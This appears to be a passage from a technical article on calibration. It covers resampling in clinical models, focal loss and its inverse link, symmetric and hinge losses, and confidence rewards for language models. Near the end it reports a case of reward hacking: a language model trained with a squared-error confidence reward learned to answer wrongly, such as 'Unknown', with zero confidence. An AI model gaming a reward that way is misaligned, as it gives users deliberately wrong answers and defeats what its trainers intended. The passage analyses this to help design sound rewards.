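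Simulations and one disease might not be representative, so Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, retrained models on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. They balanced the classes exactly in the training data only. The changes in AUC were between −0.01 and −0.002, while the average squared loss rose by 0.029 to 0.080. Here are their calibration intercepts for four of the models, with the value that the formula predicts:

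| Outcome and its share | Model | Formula | No balancing | Oversampling | Undersampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease, 11.1% | Logistic regression | −2.08 | 0.05 | −2.08 | −2.12 | −2.05 |
| Survival of sepsis, 92.6% | Gradient boosting | +2.53 | −0.46 | 2.53 | 2.54 | 2.54 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, 4.0% | XGBoost | −3.18 | −0.20 | −3.27 | −3.42 | −1.81 |
| Death within 48 hours, 4.6% | Gradient boosting | −3.03 | −0.05 | −0.91 | −3.16 | −0.36 |

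The formula is very accurate for logistic regression and for the sepsis model, which has only three features. (The sign is positive for sepsis because survival is the common outcome, so balancing makes the predicted probability of survival too low.) Undersampling follows the formula in all four rows, but oversampling and SMOTE don't follow it in the last row.

The exceptions are probably due to flexible models that nearly memorise their training data. If a decision tree keeps splitting until each group contains only events or only non-events, it outputs 0 or 1 however heavily the events are weighted. The weights affect only where the splits fall. Removing non-events does change the outputs, because the tree then assigns a larger part of the feature space to events.

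This would also explain Liu's (2026) results in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, which tested random forests and gradient boosting on five public datasets. Average ECE was 0.052 without correction, 0.058 with class weights, 0.061 with SMOTE, 0.064 with oversampling and 0.186 with undersampling. Liu concludes that the harm comes from altering the data and not from reweighting the loss. That may be right for tree ensembles, but not for models that come close to the minimiser, where class weights and oversampling are equivalent.

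In Liu's most extreme case, a dataset with 70 non-events for each event, undersampling raised the ECE from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes the increase mostly to the training set having only about 50 cases, because a control model trained on a balanced random sample of the same size had an ECE of 0.397. But the control sample was balanced too, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of losing data from the effect of changing the base rate. Multiplying the odds by 70 would raise the output for an average case from 1.4% to 50%, which is enough to cause an error of this size.

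Other studies found effects in the same direction. In *Interpretable machine learning for chronic kidney disease prediction*, SMOTE raised the ECE of a logistic regression from 0.018 to 0.179. In the Vietnamese study *Explainable machine learning for predicting in-hospital mortality in acute heart failure*, the intercepts after strong balancing were between −1.00 and −1.91, but the test set had only 13 deaths.

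*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviews the wider literature, including a comparison of 1,566 prediction models on four health databases. In that comparison, random resampling generally did not improve the AUC and led to overestimated risks. None of the 71 empirical studies the review collected reports a calibration measure, which may help explain why balancing has remained popular.

### Inverses of the losses

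When a model combines these changes, the order of the corrections matters. If a weight c multiplies the whole smoothed loss on events, the output is (1−α)·p + α/2, where p is the weighted probability, so one should undo the smoothing first and then the weight.

| Loss | Direction of distortion | Example of the minimiser | Inverse λ(q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power loss, a > 2 | Towards 1/2 | a = 3: 0.80 becomes 0.67 | q^(a−1) / (q^(a−1) + (1−q)^(a−1)) |
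| Squared loss, a = 2 | None | 0.80 stays 0.80 | q |
| Power loss, 1 < a < 2 | Away from 1/2 | a = 1.5: 0.80 becomes 0.94 | Same formula as for a > 2 |
| Generalised cross-entropy, 0 < k < 1 | Away from 1/2 | k = 0.7: 0.80 becomes 0.99 | q^(1−k) / (q^(1−k) + (1−q)^(1−k)) |
| Label smoothing, two classes | Towards 1/2 | α = 0.1: 0.80 becomes 0.77 | (q−α/2)/(1−α), only for q from α/2 to 1−α/2 |
| Weight c > 1 on events, or random resampling | Upwards | c = 10: 0.02 becomes 0.17 | q / (q + c(1−q)) |
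| SMOTE | Upwards overall, by uneven amounts | Depends on the features | None in terms of q alone |

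## Focal loss

Focal loss fails the stationarity test, yet many people choose it to get better-calibrated networks. Lin and colleagues introduced it in 2017 for object detection, where a network classifies many regions of a picture, most of them background. They wanted training to concentrate on the few hard regions instead of the many easy ones.

If p is the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome, the loss is

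−(1−p)^γ · ln p.

Focal loss multiplies log loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the predicted probability of the true class, so the factor shrinks as the prediction improves. The user chooses γ, usually between 1 and 3, and γ = 0 gives ordinary log loss. With γ = 2, an easy case with p = 0.9 contributes 1% of its log loss, and a hard case with p = 0.2 contributes 64%.

### The inverse link for yes/no events

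The partial losses are ℓ1(q) = −(1−q)^γ·ln q and ℓ0(q) = −q^γ·ln(1−q). Differentiating them gives the slopes of log loss, −1/q and 1/(1−q), each multiplied by an extra factor g:

ℓ1′(q) = −g(q)/q and ℓ0′(q) = g(1−q)/(1−q), where g(p) = (1−p)^γ − γ·p·(1−p)^(γ−1)·ln p.

The odds of λ(q) are ℓ0′(q) divided by −ℓ1′(q), as for any loss, so

odds of λ(q) = q/(1−q) · g(1−q)/g(q).

With γ = 2 and a raw output of 0.8, g(0.2) = 1.155 and g(0.8) = 0.111, so the raw odds of 4 are multiplied by 10.4, giving about 41.5. An output of 0.8 therefore corresponds to a true probability of 0.976. The inverse has no simple formula, but solving numerically gives an output of 0.627 for a true probability of 0.8.

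| True probability η | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimiser, γ = 1 | 0.07 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| Minimiser, γ = 2 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Minimiser, γ = 3 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.78 |

With γ = 2, a patient with a 1% risk gets an output of 15%.

Charoenphakdee and colleagues prove that, for yes/no events, the minimiser is underconfident for every γ > 0 unless η is 0, 1/2 or 1. In the formula, g(1−q) is larger than g(q) whenever q is above 1/2, so the true odds are more extreme than the raw odds. They also prove that λ is strictly increasing, so focal loss is a proper composite loss and the ideal model ranks cases correctly.

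With more than two classes, the correction divides each class's output by its own g and rescales the results to sum to 1. The top class's output can then be too high instead of too low. Suppose there are 1,000 classes, γ = 1, the top class gets 0.05 and the others share the rest equally. The formula gives a true probability of 0.046 for the top class, so the output is slightly overconfident. A top output above 1/2 is always too low.

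### Correcting real networks

Charoenphakdee and colleagues first tried the correction on artificial data with one feature, three classes and known probabilities. They trained small networks with log loss and with focal loss at γ = 1 and γ = 5. The networks made about the same number of classification errors. The log-loss outputs matched the true probabilities, while the focal-loss outputs were too low for the likeliest class, especially at γ = 5. Temperature scaling left a large gap, but the inverse link brought the ECE almost to zero without extra data.

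The correction had mixed results on real images. The table gives the ECE of a large network, ResNet-110, before and after the correction, taken from the reliability diagrams in *Supplementary Material of On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. The ECE here compares the model's confidence in its top answer with how often that answer is right.

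| Training data | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.026 → 0.006 | 0.081 → 0.006 | 0.132 → 0.006 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.022 → 0.039 | 0.012 → 0.037 | 0.041 → 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10, a tenth of the data | 0.142 → 0.186 | 0.119 → 0.199 | 0.076 → 0.195 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.070 → 0.117 | 0.029 → 0.118 | 0.014 → 0.128 |

On SVHN the correction removed nearly all of the error. On the other three datasets it increased the ECE in eight of nine runs, and on CIFAR-100 with γ = 3 it made the ECE nine times larger.

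The formula converts the output of the ideal minimiser, and these networks were not close to that minimiser. Charoenphakdee and colleagues suspected that the networks had overfitted, because the training labels are all 0 or 1 or because there was too little data. They supported this by showing that the correction worked less well with larger networks or less data, except on SVHN, where it worked at every network size.

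They also tried a two-step repair. They first fitted a temperature on held-out data, using focal loss as the criterion, and then applied the inverse link. The first step should move the network towards the focal-loss minimiser and so worsen its raw ECE. On CIFAR-10, the raw ECE did rise, to 0.033, 0.077 and 0.116 for γ = 1, 2 and 3, and the inverse link then reduced it to 0.012, 0.018 and 0.018. Even with a tenth of the data, the two steps gave an ECE between 0.024 and 0.051, compared with 0.186 or more for the inverse link alone. So the formula is right, but it needs an output that overfitting has not distorted.

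Focal loss and label smoothing both make the predicted probabilities less confident. On SVHN, combining focal loss with label smoothing of 0.1 gave a raw ECE between 0.21 and 0.39, and the inverse link reduced it only to about 0.09. Smoothing alone should cause the remaining error, since with ten classes it lowers a probability of 1 to 0.91.

### Better calibration from a non-proper loss

Networks trained with focal loss can be better calibrated on real test data than networks trained with log loss, which is surprising if focal loss makes predictions underconfident. In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) trained networks on eleven combinations of dataset and architecture, covering images and text. Focal loss with γ = 3 gave a lower ECE than log loss in ten of the eleven. For a ResNet-50, the ECE was 0.051 instead of 0.175 on CIFAR-100,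 and 0.019 instead of 0.153 on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Accuracy was about the same in most cases.

Later work often presents better calibration as a general property of focal loss. *Functional Properties of the Focal-Entropy* (2026), which studies the loss's minimiser, credits Mukhoti and colleagues with showing that focal loss gives better-calibrated models than log loss. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) says without qualification that using focal loss improves calibration.

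Mukhoti and colleagues trace the problem with log loss to the late stages of training, when enlarging the scores still reduces the loss. In their CIFAR-10 run, the average log loss on test images rose late in training, and all of the rise came from misclassified images, on which the network's predictions were becoming more confident.

Focal loss weakens this pressure. Mukhoti and colleagues show that its gradient in the last layer is the log-loss gradient multiplied by g(p), the same factor that appears in the inverse link. For γ = 2 and p = 0.9, g is about 0.03, so an example that the network already predicts well has almost no further effect. As expected, the last-layer weights ended up smaller than under log loss.

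They also point out that minimising focal loss gives the correct probabilities when the labels are certain, because it leaves true probabilities of 0 and 1 unchanged. On such data, any difference between focal loss and log loss comes from how far training moves an imperfect network's predictions towards 0 or 1.

The squared loss also has this advantage, even though it is proper. It beat log loss in ten of the eleven combinations, with an ECE of 0.065 for the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. Temperature scaling removes much of the difference between log loss and focal loss. On that network, it lowered the ECE from 0.175 to 0.034 for log loss and from 0.051 to 0.020 for focal loss.

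### A proper loss and a fixed step

*Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness* (Komisarenko and Kull, 2024) splits focal loss, which is a proper composite loss, into a proper loss and an inverse link, λ. Training a network with focal loss is then the same as adding λ as a fixed last step, training with the proper loss on the result, and removing λ afterwards. Since λ raises confidence, removing it lowers confidence.

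For yes/no events, the step is almost the same as temperature scaling. Dividing the score by T matches λ to within about 0.001 on the probability scale if one picks the best T for each γ, and the best values lie close to the line

1/T ≈ 0.95γ + 0.85.

For γ = 2, the line gives 1/T = 2.75, which maps a raw output of 0.8 to 0.978; the exact value is 0.976. Komisarenko and Kull also prove that λ always lies between the temperature maps with 1/T = γ+1 and 1/T = γ+1 − ½·ln(γ+1). For γ = 2 and an output of 0.8, these bounds are 0.985 and 0.968.

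They attribute the good test results to two errors that cancel. Networks trained with log loss are typically overconfident on new data and need a temperature of about 2 to 2.5. The step inside focal loss corresponds to a temperature of about 0.4 to 0.5 for the usual values of γ. The two temperatures multiply to about 1, so the network needs no further correction.

This assumes that the proper loss inside focal loss overfits about as much as log loss does. There are two reasons to believe it. First, for γ = 2, the weight function of the inner loss is 0.22 times that of log loss at a probability of 0.5, 0.25 times at 0.8 and 0.38 times at 0.99. A constant factor would make no difference, so the inner loss is log loss with a mild extra emphasis on the extremes. Second, on each dataset in the table, the corrected ECE is nearly the same for all three values of γ, for example 0.117, 0.118 and 0.128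 on CIFAR-100. Applying λ puts the step back and exposes the overfitting, which depends on the data and the network but hardly on γ.

### When the errors cancel

If this account is right, a model's overfitting under log loss should predict how it behaves under focal loss. Mukhoti and colleagues' only yes/no task, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), allows a direct check. In this task, a model decides whether a sentence from a film review is positive. It was also the only task where focal loss did worse than log loss, with an ECE of 0.161 against 0.074. The log-loss model was overconfident and needed a temperature of 1.8. For γ = 3 the line gives T = 0.27, so the focal-loss model should need a temperature of 1.8 × 0.27 = 0.49. Mukhoti and colleagues found that 0.5 worked best.

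By the same arithmetic, γ = 1 corresponds to 1/T = 1.8 and would have almost exactly cancelled the overfitting on this task, whereas γ = 3 overcorrected.

The size of the step also depends on the number of classes. The best temperature under focal loss divided by the best temperature under log loss roughly measures this size. The SST figures below are from Mukhoti and colleagues, and the other three rows are for ResNet-50 networks from Komisarenko and Kull.

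| Data | Classes | Best T, log loss | Best T, focal loss with γ = 3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 2 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 1.72 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 1.45 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 1.40 | 0.98 | 0.70 |

The ratio rises towards 1 as the number of classes grows, so the squeeze gets weaker. Komisarenko and Kull's fits for γ = 3 follow the same trend, with a ratio of about 0.35 for three classes and 0.44 for four. A value of γ that works well on a large image benchmark is therefore likely to be too high for a yes/no model.

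The best γ depends on network size because larger networks overfit more. On CIFAR-10, Charoenphakdee and colleagues got the lowest raw ECE with γ = 0 for the small ResNet-8, γ = 1 for ResNet-20 and γ = 2 for ResNet-110. With a tenth of the data, the best value for ResNet-110 was γ = 3. One would expect these results if γ has to match the amount of overfitting.

Liang, Dong and colleagues (2025) report in *Calibrating Deep Neural Network using Euclidean Distance* that ECE rose with γ for ResNet-18, MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B0 on CIFAR-10. These networks are fairly light, which may be why focal loss did not help.

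More data can make a focal-loss model's calibration worse. ResNet-8 trained with γ = 3 on a tenth of CIFAR-10 had an ECE of 0.010. When it was trained on all the data, its classification error fell from 27% to 14%, but its ECE rose to 0.091. The extra data reduced overfitting but didn't remove focal loss's squeeze on the probabilities. A team that checks a focal-loss model's calibration once and then retrains it on a larger dataset could miss the change.

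### The best case for each loss

The best evidence for log loss comes from simpler models. Charoenphakdee and colleagues trained a linear model and a network with one hidden layer on 30 further datasets, most of them small tables of measurements. Log loss gave a lower ECE than focal loss with γ = 2 on 27 of the 30 datasets with the linear model and on 29 with the network. The differences were often large. On the Magic dataset, the network's ECE was 0.010 with log loss, but 0.085, 0.148 and 0.197 with focal loss at γ = 1, 2 and 3. Applying the inverse link reduced all three focal-loss values to between 0.010 and 0.012.

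The exceptions fit the cancellation account. On KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, log loss left the hidden-layer network with an ECE of 0.082, a substantial error for focal loss to offset. Focal loss reduced the ECE to 0.054, 0.033 and 0.012 as γ increased, and applying the inverse link raised it back to between 0.081 and 0.090. With the milder γ = 1, focal loss beat log loss on six of the 30 datasets with the hidden layer.

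For large networks on hard image problems, focal loss has an advantage that we cannot explain by saying its underconfidence cancels the networks' overconfidence. Komisarenko and Kull fitted a temperature to every model before comparing them, which removes most of both effects.

| Data | ECE, log loss | ECE, focal γ = 3 | Test log loss, trained with log loss | Test log loss, trained with focal γ = 3 |
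|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.030 | 0.013 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.056 | 0.022 | 2.21 | 2.04 |

Focal loss did better on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet even when measured by log loss. Since log loss is proper, this means the probabilities were better, not just that the level of confidence was convenient. A plausible reason is that, as Mukhoti and colleagues point out, focal loss trains the network less on cases it has already learned. On CIFAR-10, focal loss was worse on both measures and slightly less accurate.

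Komisarenko and Kull's method, focal temperature scaling, fits a temperature and then applies the focal step with a second fitted parameter. It lowered the ECE further for every model they tried, including those trained with log loss, so it doesn't require training with focal loss. On CIFAR-100, the log-loss network's ECE fell from 0.030 to 0.021.

Focal loss is hard to justify for a yes/no model. It lowers the model's confidence most when there are two classes, and the inverse link corrects this reliably only if the model has not overfitted much. If held-out data is available, one can fit a temperature to a log-loss model instead of hoping that focal loss's underconfidence cancels the overconfidence from overfitting. Focal loss makes more sense for a large network that clearly overfits, though the network's outputs still need checking on test data.

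### Variants and newer results

Several variants try to keep the benefits of focal loss without the underconfidence. *Uncertainty Weighted Gradients for Model Calibration* (2025) describes one of them, dual focal loss, which adds the probability of the second most likely class to the weighting factor.

Liang and colleagues add the squared loss to focal loss, expecting the sum to recover the true probabilities because the squared loss is proper. The sum fails the stationarity test, so it is not proper, although *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* states that it is strictly proper. The squared loss has zero slope at q = η, so with γ = 2 the sum has the same remainder of 1.04 at 0.8 as focal loss alone. The addition still helps, because it moves the minimiser closer to η. If both parts have equal weight, a true probability of 0.8 gives an output of 0.67 instead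 of 0.63.

In *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration*, Zhou, Gruber and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers have reported better calibration with inverse focal loss, −(1+p)^γ·ln p, even though it gives easy cases more weight and focal loss gives them less. For yes/no events with γ = 1, its inverse link turns an output of 0.8 into 0.68, so its minimiser is overconfident and it cannot offset a network's overconfidence the way focal loss does. Zhou and colleagues cite an argument that focal loss may suppress information about how hard each case is, which would make later recalibration less effective. If so, inverse focal loss could still do well after recalibration, even with worse raw outputs.

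*Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration* (2025) found that focal loss gave worse calibration than an uncorrected baseline on one of the two versions of CIFAR-100 it used. It concluded that the effect of focal loss depends heavily on the network and the network's features.

Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, distinguish a language model's level of confidence from the quality of its ranking. They had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 questions, trained it on its own answers, and repeated this for five rounds. Before training, they calibrated the model with a temperature, which they then kept fixed so that any later change in confidence would be visible on 600 multiple-choice questions. They ran each loss with three random seeds.

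| After five rounds | Log loss | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence minus accuracy | +0.049 | −0.132 |
| ECE with the original temperature | 0.090 | 0.147 |
| ECE with a new temperature, chosen without labels | 0.090 | 0.094 |
| AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones | 0.704 | 0.742 |

Training with log loss made the model overconfident, while focal loss made it underconfident by more than twice as much, so its raw probabilities were worse. But the focal-loss model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than the log-loss model's did, and better than the original model's, which had an AUC of 0.711. Sumit and colleagues chose the new temperature by matching the average spread of the model's predictions to that of the calibrated original. This temperature removed most of the focal-loss model's extra calibration error and kept the better ranking.

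## Losses and rewards that push predictions to the extremes

Focal loss moves predictions towards 1/2, and its inverse link can correct this. The absolute loss moves predictions to 0 or 1, which no function of the output can undo, because very different true probabilities give the same output. The hinge loss, a family of noise-resistant losses, and some of the rewards used to train language models have the same effect.

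### The absolute loss

The expected absolute loss of the output q is

η(1−q) + (1−η)q = η − (2η−1)·q.

This expected loss is a straight line in q, so it is minimised at q = 1 for every η above 1/2 and at q = 0 for every η below. The distance of η from 1/2 affects only the steepness of the line. Moving the output from 0 to 1 lowers the expected loss by 0.02 when η = 0.51 and by 0.98 when η = 0.99.

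Absolute error is a sensible loss for quantities such as house prices. It is smallest at the median, which for a list of zeros and ones is the more common of the two. Squared error is smallest at the mean, which for the same list is the fraction of ones.

When an event has probability η > 1/2, an honest forecaster, who predicts η, has an expected absolute loss of 2η(1−η), while an exaggerator, who rounds the prediction up to 1, has an expected loss of 1−η. For η = 0.9, these are 0.18 and 0.10. In the climate with 250 days at η = 0.8 and 750 at η = 0.2, the honest forecaster averages 0.32, while the exaggerator, who also rounds probabilities below 1/2 down to 0, averages 0.20. Under squared loss, the honest forecaster does better, averaging 0.16 compared with 0.20 for the exaggerator.

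For human forecasters, this loss takes the form of the linear score, which is the probability they gave to the outcome that occurred, or 1 minus the absolute loss. The linear score is easy to explain and, unlike the log score, never gives an infinite penalty, but Winkler pointed out in 1969 that it encourages people to overstate the probability of the outcome they think most likely. Gneiting and Raftery repeated the warning in their 2007 review of scoring rules, and noted that a score proposed for weather forecasts in 1999 resembles the linear score and is not proper either.

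The linear score would also have defeated the purpose of Shuford and colleagues, who wanted students to give a probability for every answer to a test question. A student who believes that three answers have probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25% gets the highest expected score by putting 100% on the first, as in ordinary multiple choice. Subtracting half the sum of the squared probabilities from the score fixes this. For yes/no events, the result is 1/2 minus the squared loss.

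### The hinge loss and symmetric losses

Because of the hinge loss's kinks, its best score is 1 for every η between 1/2 and 1, and −1 for every η between 0 and 1/2. Between these two scores, the expected loss is 1 − (2η−1)·v, which is again linear in v. Substituting v = 2q−1 makes it exactly twice the expected absolute loss.

Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, prove that a whole family behaves this way. Let φ(v) be the loss of score v when the event happens and φ(−v) the loss when it does not. They call the loss symmetric if φ(v) + φ(−v) is a constant K. (This is stricter than treating the two outcomes alike, which log loss and squared loss also do.) Replacing φ(−v) with K − φ(v) in the expected loss gives

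(2η−1)·φ(v) + (1−η)·K.

The second term does not depend on v. The best v is therefore M, the minimiser of φ, whenever η is above 1/2, and −M whenever η is below 1/2, so η cannot be recovered from it. The inverse link λ cannot recover η either. It equals 1/2 wherever the loss is not flat, because the slopes for the two outcomes are equal and opposite.

The family includes the sigmoid loss, 1/(1+e^v), which is the absolute loss of a network whose last step is a sigmoid. It has no minimum, so M is infinite. The family also includes the unhinged loss, 1−v, which is the hinge loss without the cut-off at zero.

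People use these losses because they tolerate wrong labels. Randomly flipping fewer than half of the labels pulls η towards 1/2, as label smoothing does, but never across it. The minimiser of a symmetric loss depends only on which side of 1/2 η is on, so the flips do not change it. For the same reason, η cannot be recovered from the minimiser.

The benefit can be large. Charoenphakdee and colleagues trained small networks on 500 cases labelled positive, of which 65% were really positive, and 500 labelled negative, of which 45% were really positive. The table gives the average of the accuracy on cases that were really positive and the accuracy on cases that were really negative.

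| Dataset | Unhinged | Sigmoid | Logistic | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spambase | 84.1% | 80.9% | 72.6% | 69.5% |
| waveform | 87.1% | 85.4% | 75.8% | 69.2% |
| twonorm | 96.7% | 95.4% | 80.2% | 71.6% |
| mushroom | 91.1% | 94.4% | 81.3% | 72.2% |

With clean labels, the losses performed about equally. The unhinged loss performed very badly on larger image networks trained for this kind of accuracy, possibly because it has no lower bound. The paper's proposed loss, the barrier hinge, is a straight line between −50 and 50 in the experiments, with steep walls on either side. It performed better on the image networks, but its ideal score is 50 whether η is 0.51 or 0.99.

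Symmetric losses can still give a ranking, though not probabilities, if one trains on pairs of cases and applies the loss to the difference between their scores. Charoenphakdee and colleagues prove that if the loss never rises with v and is falling at v = 0, the best scores then rank the cases by η.

### The smoothed hinge

The hinge loss becomes a proper composite loss as soon as one rounds off its corner. The smoothed hinge is

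φ(v) = (1/a)·ln(1 + e^(a(1−v))),

where a larger a gives a sharper corner. Writing S for the sigmoid function, the loss has slope −S(a(1−v)) when the event happens and S(a(1+v)) when it does not, so the inverse link is

λ(v) = S(a(1+v)) / (S(a(1+v)) + S(a(1−v))).

This function rises strictly from 0 to 1, so every η has its own score.

| Raw score v | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
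| True probability, a = 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| True probability, a = 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| True probability, a = 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At a = 10, scores from 0 to 0.5 all correspond to a probability of about 0.50, while scores from 0.9 to 1.1 correspond to probabilities from 0.58 to 0.79.

For positive v, S(a(1+v)) goes to 1 as a grows. When v is below 1, S(a(1−v)) also goes to 1, so λ goes to 1/2. When v is above 1, S(a(1−v)) goes to 0, so λ goes to 1. In the limit, λ jumps from 1/2 to 1 at v = 1, as it does for the hinge. The preprint of Reid and Williamson's paper incorrectly gives the hinge as the limit a → 0 instead of a → ∞. Near a = 0, the loss is a constant plus half the unhinged loss. They correctly observe that all the probability estimates crowd around 1/2 there, but this describes the unhinged loss.

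Solving for the score shows how the probabilities bunch together. For η above 1/2 and large a,

v ≈ 1 + (1/a)·ln((2η−1)/(1−η)).

At a = 10, the best scores for η = 0.51, 0.8 and 0.99 are 0.68, 1.11 and 1.46. At a = 100, they are 0.97, 1.01 and 1.05. If the score for η = 0.8 at a = 10 is off by up to 0.05 from 1.11, the resulting probability can be anywhere from 0.74 to 0.86.

The weight function, which measures how much a small error in the probability adds to the loss, is about 1/(a·η(1−η)(2η−1)) for η above 1/2, compared with 1/(η(1−η)) for log loss. At η = 0.8 and a = 10, the smoothed hinge has one sixth of the weight of log loss, so the same excess loss allows an error in the probability about 2.4 times as large as under log loss. At a = 100, the error can be 7.7 times as large. The probability is recoverable for any finite a, but training constrains it less as a increases and the corner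 gets sharper.

### Rewards for a stated confidence

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by sampling responses, giving each a reward, and making the better-rewarded ones more likely. Maximising the average reward is the same as minimising its negative, so the earlier tests apply. If the model gives an answer with a confidence c, then c corresponds to q, and the probability p that the answer is right corresponds to η. The table gives the expected reward for three reward rules when p = 0.7.

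| Reward if right, if wrong | c = 0.5 | c = 0.7 | c = 1 | Best c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong: 1, 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | Any |
| Linear: −(1−c), −c | −0.50 | −0.42 | −0.30 | 1 |
| Squared error: −(1−c)², −c² | −0.25 | −0.21 | −0.30 | 0.7 |

The right-or-wrong reward, which is standard for training models to reason, does not depend on the stated confidence c. Training with it does not favor any value of c, so c can stay where it was.

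The same reward varies with the "probability" if that means the chance that the model picks an option. Suppose a model picks "yes" with probability q and gets 1 for a correct pick. Its expected reward is ηq + (1−η)(1−q), which equals 1 minus the expected absolute loss, so the best q is 0 or 1.

*SanSi* (2026) and *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describe the same fix for models that choose among listed options. Both subtract the probability the model gave its chosen option from the reward. Let p_k be the model's probability for option k and d_k the chance that k is right. The average training step then follows Σ(d_k − p_k)·∇p_k, where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. This is the negative gradient of ½Σ(p_k − d_k)², half the Brier score. *SanSi* reports ECEs of 0.093, 0.071 and 0.064 in three runs with this reward, against 0.099, 0.100 and 0.079 with direct training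 on the labels. Accuracy was about 72% for both methods.

*Narrow Decision Models* recommends the direct loss whenever the right answer is known, because it has the same optimum as the reward without the sampling noise. The reward is useful when only the chosen option's result is known. For example, sending a message to the wrong department shows that the choice was wrong, but not which department was right.

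### When confidence rewards teach wrong answers

A model that chooses both its answer and its confidence can exploit the squared-error reward. If its confidence equals p, the probability that its answer is correct, the expected reward is −p(1−p), which reaches its maximum of 0 when p is 0 or 1. A model that is unsure of the right answer can therefore always get the maximum reward by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and a confidence of 0.

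Models trained with a squared-error reward can learn to give wrong answers with zero confidence. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 with a range of rewards. With the squared-error reward alone, its accuracy on easy mathematics problems was 0.03%, compared with 95% with the right-or-wrong reward. A typical response was "Unknown" with confidence 0.

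Adding 1 for a right answer solves the problem. The expected reward with honest confidence is then p − p(1−p) = p², which always rises with p. The balance matters, though. If the squared error counts double, the expected reward is p(2p−1), which is negative for p below 1/2, so a deliberate wrong answer is better on hard questions. Here is the accuracy on a set of questions about short texts, some of which lack the relevant paragraphs:

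| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Right-or-wrong, minus squared error | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Right-or-wrong, minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Squared error only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the balanced reward from a setting where the model may abstain. The model gets 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t−1 for abstaining, where t is a risk threshold. Answering has the higher expected reward exactly when the probability p of being right is above t. If the model answers whenever its stated confidence c is at least t, averaging the reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives 1−(1−c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, which is another example of a proper loss built as a sum over thresholds.

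### What happened in question answering

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison of a flat reward with a proper one in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions whose answers depend on two paragraphs, and removed neither, one or both of these paragraphs from the text the model saw. One model got a right-or-wrong reward, and another got the same reward minus the squared error of its stated confidence. They also trained models with each reward on mathematics.

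| Test | Reward | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text questions | Untrained | 39.7% | 0.53 |
| Text questions | Right-or-wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 |
| Text questions | With squared error | 62.1% | 0.03 |
| Six other tests, same models | Right-or-wrong | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Six other tests, same models | With squared error | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Right-or-wrong | 72.9% | 0.26 |
| Mathematics | With squared error | 72.7% | 0.10 |

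The right-or-wrong model seems to have reported near-certain confidence almost every time. On the text questions it was wrong 37% of the time, its ECE and average squared loss were both 0.37, and its confidence separated right from wrong answers no better than chance (an AUC of 0.50). At that error rate, a constant confidence of 1 would produce the same ECE, squared loss and AUC. The untrained model was already very overconfident, and a flat reward does nothing to correct that.

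Prompting improved calibration much less than changing the reward did. When Damani and colleagues instructed the model trained with a right-or-wrong reward to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with a squared-error reward had an ECE of 0.09 even without this analysis.

Tan and colleagues found the same pattern with three small models and four datasets. The right-or-wrong reward gave the most overconfident models, while the squared-error reward gave well-calibrated ones. They also tested strictly proper rewards that penalise errors unequally across the range. One of these has a weight of about 0.19 at a confidence of 0.9, compared with 2 for squared error, so it is almost flat there. As expected, the model trained with it was only slightly less overconfident than the one trained with the right-or-wrong reward.

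Another of their rewards makes the linear score proper by changing only the score for a wrong answer. A right answer still scores c, but a wrong one scores c + ln(1−c), which follows from Pruss's formula. This reward gave good calibration on one mathematics dataset with little change in accuracy, but on another, accuracy on easy problems fell from 53% to 33%.

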